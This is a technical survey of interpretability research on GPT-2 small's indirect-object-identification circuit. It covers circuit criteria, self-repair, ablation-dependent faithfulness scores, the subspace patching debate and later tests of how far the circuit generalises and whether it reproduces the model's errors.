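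The remaining three heads in these two classes have blurrier attention patterns. They act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the researchers thought they might amplify the position signal. One of them, head 0.10, did not attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated token in the random-token test, but it did in ordinary text when the token was a name.

The tests on random tokens are valuable because a label based on one kind of sentence may not hold for other text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head that other researchers had called a previous token head in another model's circuit for this task. In 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

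### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that fill in

While searching for heads that directly affect the logits, Wang and colleagues also found two that worked against the right answer. Patching them raised the logit difference. Like name movers, these heads attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output-value matrix and repeated the copying test, these negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

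The researchers then removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads were the main source of the answer. Other heads that had previously contributed little now raised the right name's logit. The negative name movers also lowered that logit less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. Because of this compensation, the 5% drop alone would make the name movers seem nearly irrelevant.

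Wang and colleagues selected eight of the heads that took over and called them backup name movers. Each had to change the logit difference by more than 2%, an arbitrary cut-off, and not belong to another class. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second. The researchers guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had led the model to compensate for missing parts.

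### Three criteria for a circuit

The backup heads showed that a circuit can perform the task well and still omit parts that the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference after mean-ablating every attention head outside C.

The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

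|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. At these averages, the full model favours the right name by odds of about 35 to 1 and the circuit by about 22 to 1.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each position in the sentence, which gives 2,304 head-position pairs for a 16-token sentence. The circuit uses about 1.1% of them.

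"Interpretability in the Wild" shows why faithfulness is not enough with a hypothetical model that has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 whether one or both circuits are working, a researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism.

Completeness catches this error. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, the circuit and the model should still perform similarly after K has been removed from both, so that

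|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small, where C \ K means C without K. In the example, let the proposed circuit be C₁ and remove all of it. Nothing is left of the proposed circuit, so its score is 0. The model still has C₂ and scores 3.5.

The third criterion, minimality, excludes irrelevant nodes. For every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

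is large. In other words, removing v should matter at least when K is already missing. If the proposed circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one node of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works. Once C₂ is gone, removing that node lowers the score from 3.5 to 0, so the node belongs in the circuit.

### Where the circuit failed

Every head passed the minimality test. For instance, once previous token head 2.2 was removed, also removing the other one, 4.11, lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. But the test was easy to pass, because Wang and colleagues accepted any change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. They also chose K, the set of heads removed beforehand, separately for each head to bring out its effect, and removing backup head 9.0 still changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

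Completeness was harder to test because a circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets. The researchers first tried removing ten random subsets from both the circuit and the model, then each class of heads, and the two scores stayed close every time. They then used a greedy search, which chose heads to remove one at a time to make the gap between the scores as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

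The sets behind these failures are small and hard to interpret. One consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Because the sets mix several classes of heads, they don't identify a particular missing part. The failures mean that researchers can't rely on the circuit to predict the effect of an arbitrary combination of ablations. They don't show that the circuit usually fails, because the greedy search looked for the worst cases.

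For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the three blurrier heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but had not shown this for the full circuit. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

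The faithfulness score can also hide errors because it compares averages. Suppose the model scores 3.5 on each of two sentences and a circuit scores 6 and 1. Both average 3.5, so the gap is 0 even though the circuit is off by 2.5 on each sentence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out this problem and usually measure the error on each input before averaging. They note that averaging first can still be useful for canceling out unrelated tendencies, such as a general preference for common words.

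### Sentences designed to mislead the model

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If GPT-2 small picks the right name by avoiding repeated ones, repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence.

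To check whether the added length alone caused the errors, they ran a control in which the extra sentence repeated the subject instead ("John had a good day"). The model then preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, and its logit difference rose slightly to 3.64. The errors therefore came from repeating the right name.

This prediction came true, but it is a modest test of the circuit, because someone who knew only the rule about repeated names could have made it without studying any attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that enough trial and error would have found these sentences. The model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time, even though the rule would discard both names. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis did not cover.

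### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads. The researchers focused on these because only attention heads move information between positions, and they left all the MLPs running when they measured the circuit's performance at 87% of the full model's. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Removing the first MLP alone had a similar effect. The MLPs are clearly necessary, but the researchers did not explain what they do.

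The explanation also leaves open why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Path patching found heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but none with a significant direct effect on their queries. For lack of time, the researchers did not check in the weights how the duplicate token heads detect a repeated token, or repeat the detailed weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads. The explanation is therefore less complete than the one for curve detectors, whose discoverers understood the connections well enough to build a working copy.

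The number of heads depends partly on the thresholds researchers choose, such as the 2% cut-off for backup heads. In an earlier abstract, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads, also in seven classes.

It was also unclear how far the circuit extends to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of these heads did not attend to either name. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. He also published a list of open problems that two of the researchers had suggested. One of the two, Arthur Conmy, reported that GPT-Neo, a model the same size as GPT-2 small, performs the task by combining MLPs, whereas a family of models trained at Stanford all seemed to share one method.

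### A procedure to copy

Later researchers adopted the procedure more readily than the particular heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) set out the practice of this and similar studies as explicit steps. Researchers first choose a clearly defined behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric. They then represent the model as a graph of components and remove connections until only those needed for the behaviour remain. *MechRL* (2026) still follows this workflow, but trains a program to remove the connections. People still have to work out what the remaining components compute.

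Wang and colleagues taught researchers to start at the output, where a component's effect is easiest to measure, and work backwards to its causes. They also treated the choice of contrast sentences as part of their argument. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the dataset part of a behaviour's definition, so a circuit that explains one set of prompts may not explain another.

"Interpretability in the Wild" set numerical standards for circuits and reported that its own circuit failed the hardest test, which was for completeness. Researchers can easily leave this test out when they automate the search for circuits. A program that removes components as long as the metric holds steady can discard one of two parallel circuits and still report a faithful result, which is the error that the completeness test was designed to detect.

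## 2023–2024: what the heads do, and what the circuit's score measures

Wang and colleagues named most of the heads in their circuit after what the heads do in one kind of sentence. They could only guess why two heads lower the logit of the right name, why other heads take over when the name movers are missing, and what the position signal encodes. Over the next two years, other researchers worked on all three questions, and some asked whether the circuit would still score 87% if it were measured differently.

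### A general job for a negative name mover

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two negative name movers, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly does one thing:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
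3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The head does this whether the copied word is right or wrong. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary".

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a residual stream that predicts a token makes the head attend more to that token than to any other. Both tests use an idealised input in which each position holds information about only one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore also ran an ablation on real text that removed everything except the proposed mechanism. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered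 each token's own logit. The share of the head's effect that this explains is

1 − D(kept) / D(removed)

D(removed) is how far the model's predictions shift, measured by KL divergence, when the researchers mean-ablate the head's direct contribution to the output. D(kept) is the shift when only the proposed mechanism remains. The mechanism's share of the head's effect is 1 − D(kept)/D(removed). For example, if D(removed) is 0.10 and D(kept) is 0.023, the share is 77%. The measured share was 76.9%.

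This figure covers general text, whereas most of the 2022 labels are based on a single task. It leaves out the head's smaller effects through later components. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain how strongly the head acts in a given context. Removing the head's direct contribution turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the earlier guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions. But they point out that this effect could be a by-product of suppressing naive copying. In GPT-2 medium, two of the three heads that most oppose the right name show the same attention pattern.

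### Heads with several jobs

Few heads are so easy to describe. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten features that were closely related to one another, so the team estimated that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. The estimate is rough because it relies on a person's judgement of a few features per head. A separate experiment confirmed that head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, does more than one job. Removing it damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in its layer.

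They also found that two induction heads that had seemed redundant behave differently. Head 5.5, which belongs to the name circuit, attends strongly to the next token after a single matching token. Head 5.1 does so mainly after two or more. When the researchers left only one matching token in real examples, the share of 5.1's attention on the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's share was still 0.43.

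The autoencoders were most useful for the position signal. Three features in layer 5 clearly affected the logit difference, and they seemed to depend on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoders, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". When the replacements came from sentences with different names and extra words both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When the replacements came from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

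The distance between the two occurrences therefore matters little, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to matter. The remaining 43% suggests that "and" is not the full explanation either. "Alongside" may partly have the same effect, or the outputs may carry other useful information.

### How models compensate for an ablation

Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout taught GPT-2 small to compensate for missing name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not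 necessary for this compensation, now called self-repair, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

Because of self-repair, a head's importance depends on how researchers measure it. Its direct effect (DE) is what it adds to the right token's logit by itself. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the head and let everything later respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

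self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models on general text, using a million tokens for most models. Self-repair was common in later layers, but incomplete and erratic. Later components could make up for a head's loss on one token but not the next, and sometimes overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

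Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and is not evidence of backup mechanisms.

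Components that oppose a head also produce self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Copy suppression works in the same way. In the name task, removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction for the two negative name movers to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that these two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

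The backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they can copy it when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that controls this. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also copy names in general text, and that they began copying in the name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They suggested that several heads can do this job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that it has been done. If so, the "backup" heads are ordinary name movers that come later in the model. This is speculative, and Rushing and Nanda noted that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

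Self-repair means a small drop after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda thought this was less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. However, researchers may misjudge borderline components, and self-repair can be complete on narrow tasks.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the problem for the backup name movers. When heads are ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a random backup head ranks above a random other head only 60–75% of the time, depending on the value used to replace the removed head's output (chance is 50%). A ranking based on removing heads in combination raises this to 94–97%.

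### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. They then retested the name-picking circuit, changing one part of the original method at a time.

| Change to the 2022 method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
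| Use values from a sentence with three different names instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than when the indirect object comes first |
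| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

Ablating whole heads leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including those Wang and colleagues had not drawn. Ablating individual connections also removes the undrawn ones, so it tests the published diagram more exactly. With the specified token positions, this test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The ablated connections must, on balance, work against the right name. If Wang and colleagues had seen this score, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different connections.

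The circuit's score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before the circuit's is divided by the model's, or a percentage is calculated for each sentence and then averaged. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second method gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the model's difference is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size. They also found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

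They then showed that the ablation method can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained on data. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections provides only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

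Three automated methods for finding circuits use or approximate resample ablation. They had seemed to make mistakes on this model when other researchers graded them against the zero-ablation answer. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the resample-ablation answer perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to the name task. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, but zero ablation removes it, so a circuit tested with zero ablation would also need the parts that supply it. Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers must specify the ablation as well as the prompts to define a circuit. But they thought some choices were better than others, and that researchers who describe a circuit in terms of connections and token positions should test it in those terms.

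The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation and tests them by substituting values from altered prompts. With mean ablation instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

### An effect that exists only under patching

Since components can carry several features at once, researchers also patch single directions within them. To patch from run A into run B along a direction v of length 1, they change only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

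patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the two activations' values along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even if the model does not normally use v.

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first also varies with the input, but it cannot affect the output because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though changing its value would change the output.

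Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and patching the second changes nothing, and both leave the output at 1. But patching along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching the third unit would give. The diagonal patch uses the variation in the irrelevant first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

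This can happen in MLPs because many dimensions of their neurons' activations cannot affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so there are at least 2,304 such dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and had seemed unimportant in 2022. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. Patching along the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They found an effective direction even after replacing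 the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same search worked properly in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along the direction it found reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers' queries cannot read. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

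### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that even a genuine representation will usually lie partly in dimensions that the next layer ignores, so removing that part can make a correct finding look false.

They illustrated this with the third unit of the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first vector has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. In the example above, patching with the second vector alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the third unit is an illusion, even though it accounts for all of the network's output.

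The result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the diagonal direction then passes the test too, so researchers can't use this network to check whether the test distinguishes real directions from illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the roles of the three units are partly arbitrary, because a rotation of the hidden layer turns the diagonal into the direction that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

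Wu and colleagues also thought the effect in GPT-2 small was too weak to count as a finding, because the 46.7% reduction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues considered the effect large for a single component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal and three effects of this size would change the answer.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost none in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether an effect that appears only under patching is a discovery about the model or an artefact of the experiment. The reply gives no alternative explanation for the results for the whole MLP or for random weights. Those results are good reasons not to conclude from a successful patch alone that a model uses the patched direction.

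### What changed in the 2022 account

Later work strengthened the central claim that S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention mainly through a position signal. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for that signal using only the model's answers, then confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it. Wu and colleagues showed that the signal is less concentrated than one would expect from a list of four heads. No single head in layer 8 was enough to carry it, and the layer's two S-inhibition heads together produced the expected answer less than 20% of the time.

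The head labels needed more correction. "Negative name mover" describes one case of a broader function, and "backup name mover" may not refer to a separate kind of head. The circuit still describes what these heads do in indirect object identification, but the labels do not predict how the heads behave in other tasks.

The faithfulness score now needs its method stated alongside it. Some recent studies test this directly: *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares several interventions on the same heads. The formula has changed too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

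(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the average score with everything ablated. If the model scores 3.5, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 80%, whereas dividing 3 by 3.5 gives 86%.

The same 2026 paper also uses a definition of "completeness" that is easier to satisfy. It counts a circuit as complete if removing the whole circuit hurts the model's performance about as much as ablating everything. This is the case of the 2022 test where the set K is the entire circuit. A circuit can pass it and still fail on smaller sets of heads, where the 2022 circuit failed.

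## 2024–2026: other prompts, the model's mistakes, and rival circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit using 15 sentence templates in one model, GPT-2 small, and scored it on sentences that the model almost always gets right. Researchers have since run the circuit on different sentences, looked for it in other models and tasks, and checked whether it makes the same mistakes as the full model. Some have asked whether other circuits would pass the same tests.

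### Sentences that should defeat the rule

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit discards any repeated name, but this rule gives no answer when both names occur twice. They had tested such sentences on GPT-2 small, but not on the circuit alone. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on two variants of the prompt. The first inserts "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink, so the correct name, Mary, occurs twice. The second also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so her name occurs three times.

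| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit did better than the whole model on both variants, although it should have failed on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the standard test, in which researchers mean-ablate everything outside the circuit. The published circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John", so those heads can still signal that "John" is repeated, but the ablation removes the same signal for "Mary". The remaining signal in effect marks "John" as the name to avoid. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

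This problem could not appear in the original sentences because they repeat only one name. Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which added 10 connections to the original 110, or 20 for three mentions. The restored connections made the circuit worse at the task but a better description of the model, with the extended circuits reaching 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

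Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalises well, since the extended versions use the same 26 heads. The evidence is strongest for the name movers and S-inhibition heads, because a new search of the whole model found no important additions to either class. The complete overlap in heads arises partly because the researchers made the new circuits by adding connections to the old one.

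The heads therefore keep their roles, but the rule needs replacing. When both names are repeated, the S-inhibition heads receive signals from both, and the model must somehow favour one. Two of these heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model. Previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues left the details of how the model favours one name to future work.

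### Circuits from other sentence forms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the task, such as adding a third person, using the passive voice or replacing names with single letters. They ran an automated search on each variant separately, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They compared 21 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with seven or eight billion parameters. In three pairs, none of them in GPT-2 small, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 14 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in four pairs neither did.

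If a circuit transfers in only one direction, it may just be that one sentence form needs part of the mechanism that the other needs. Failure in both directions is better evidence that the mechanisms differ. However, Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so these counts do not show how badly the circuits performed.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. When they searched for one circuit on a mix of both sets of prompts, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Almost all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the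 mixed result could easily take it for one mechanism. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group.

Circuits can also have different connections but work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task similar to the one used to test induction heads, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

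To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests correctly separated the two mechanisms, which makes the negative result more convincing, although it does not cover features inside a component or differences between token positions.

Both studies support testing a circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it. Low overlap in connections shows little by itself, because the circuits that Makou and colleagues found were different and still transferred. The failed transfers that Rai and colleagues found are harder to dismiss.

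### Other models and other tasks

Wang and colleagues could not match all the important heads in GPT-2 medium to the classes they found in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the search and found every class of head in the larger model. The main difference was a negative head, 19.1, which was the most important head for the logit difference. It attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all names and work against the right one.

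Merullo and colleagues then studied a task without names. After one solved example, the prompt lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The researchers took the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two sets contained 32 different heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy an answer. In between, the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the late heads away from a word, while the colour task uses three other heads to steer them towards the word to copy. When the researchers stopped those three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to random heads in the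 same layers had almost no effect.

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the late heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The experiment shows that this part of the name circuit works on material other than names, but not that the model normally uses inhibition here, because the researchers had to supply the wrong answers themselves. Merullo and colleagues also note that GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years shares almost nothing with its name circuit, so this kind of reuse isn't automatic.

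The circuit also persists as models train and grow, though less exactly. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the algorithm for the name task stays stable even when individual heads take on or lose a role, sometimes late in training. Circuits in larger models have more components. The heads found in GPT-2 small are therefore a poor guide to another model. The sequence of steps is a reasonable first guess, although GPT-Neo reportedly performs the task with MLPs.

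### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one in fewer than 1% of the standard sentences, so a circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time. An average score therefore depends very little on whether a circuit also explains the model's mistakes. To measure this separately, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*) generated 100,000 sentences, found 884 that the model got wrong, and compared the published circuit with the model on all 884 and on 10,000 that the model got right.

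With mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, and gave the correct name in the other cases. Under the same ablation, circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though the searches favored circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, whether or not the model was right.

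When the model makes an error, it often prefers the wrong answer by only a small margin, which a small disturbance could reverse. To test whether this explained the circuit's lower agreement with the model on errors, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors, so small margins explain little of the gap. Resample ablation raised agreement on errors to 40.6% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.2%.

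Zhang and colleagues then looked for the circuit's missing parts. Their program selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position, to reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

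The extension more than triples the 26 head-position pairs in the original, so some improvement might come from size alone. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding only a bias towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the same loss of correct answers. The chosen heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

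Zhang and colleagues traced two ways in which the omitted heads cause errors. The first involves the object being given, which the published explanation leaves out. For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model outputs "Courtney". Some omitted heads bring in information from "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads write. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. Patching only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Replacing the information from the object with information from "snack" made the extended circuit produce the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed undid 68 of these corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads.

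In the second way, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name at its position. The name movers then attend to that name less and the negative name movers attend to it more, and both changes favour the wrong answer. Patching the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) also reported that the object matters, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of sentences in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 7.5% of sentences with other objects. They counted any next word other than the right name as a failure, so some failures may be continuations such as "the keys to the house", in which the model never chose between the names. A sparse-autoencoder feature for cryptographic keys was the strongest sign of failure, but removing it did not restore the right answers.

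Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. If a circuit gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one, it is missing something that determined the model's answer. But a circuit can also match the model's answers for the wrong reasons. In some of their experiments, they raised error agreement by choosing different replacement values for the ablated parts, then found that a constant bias towards the repeated name did at least as well, even though such a bias doesn't explain how the model makes a mistake.

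### More than one circuit

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of A and B is true as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which are different algorithms with the same results.

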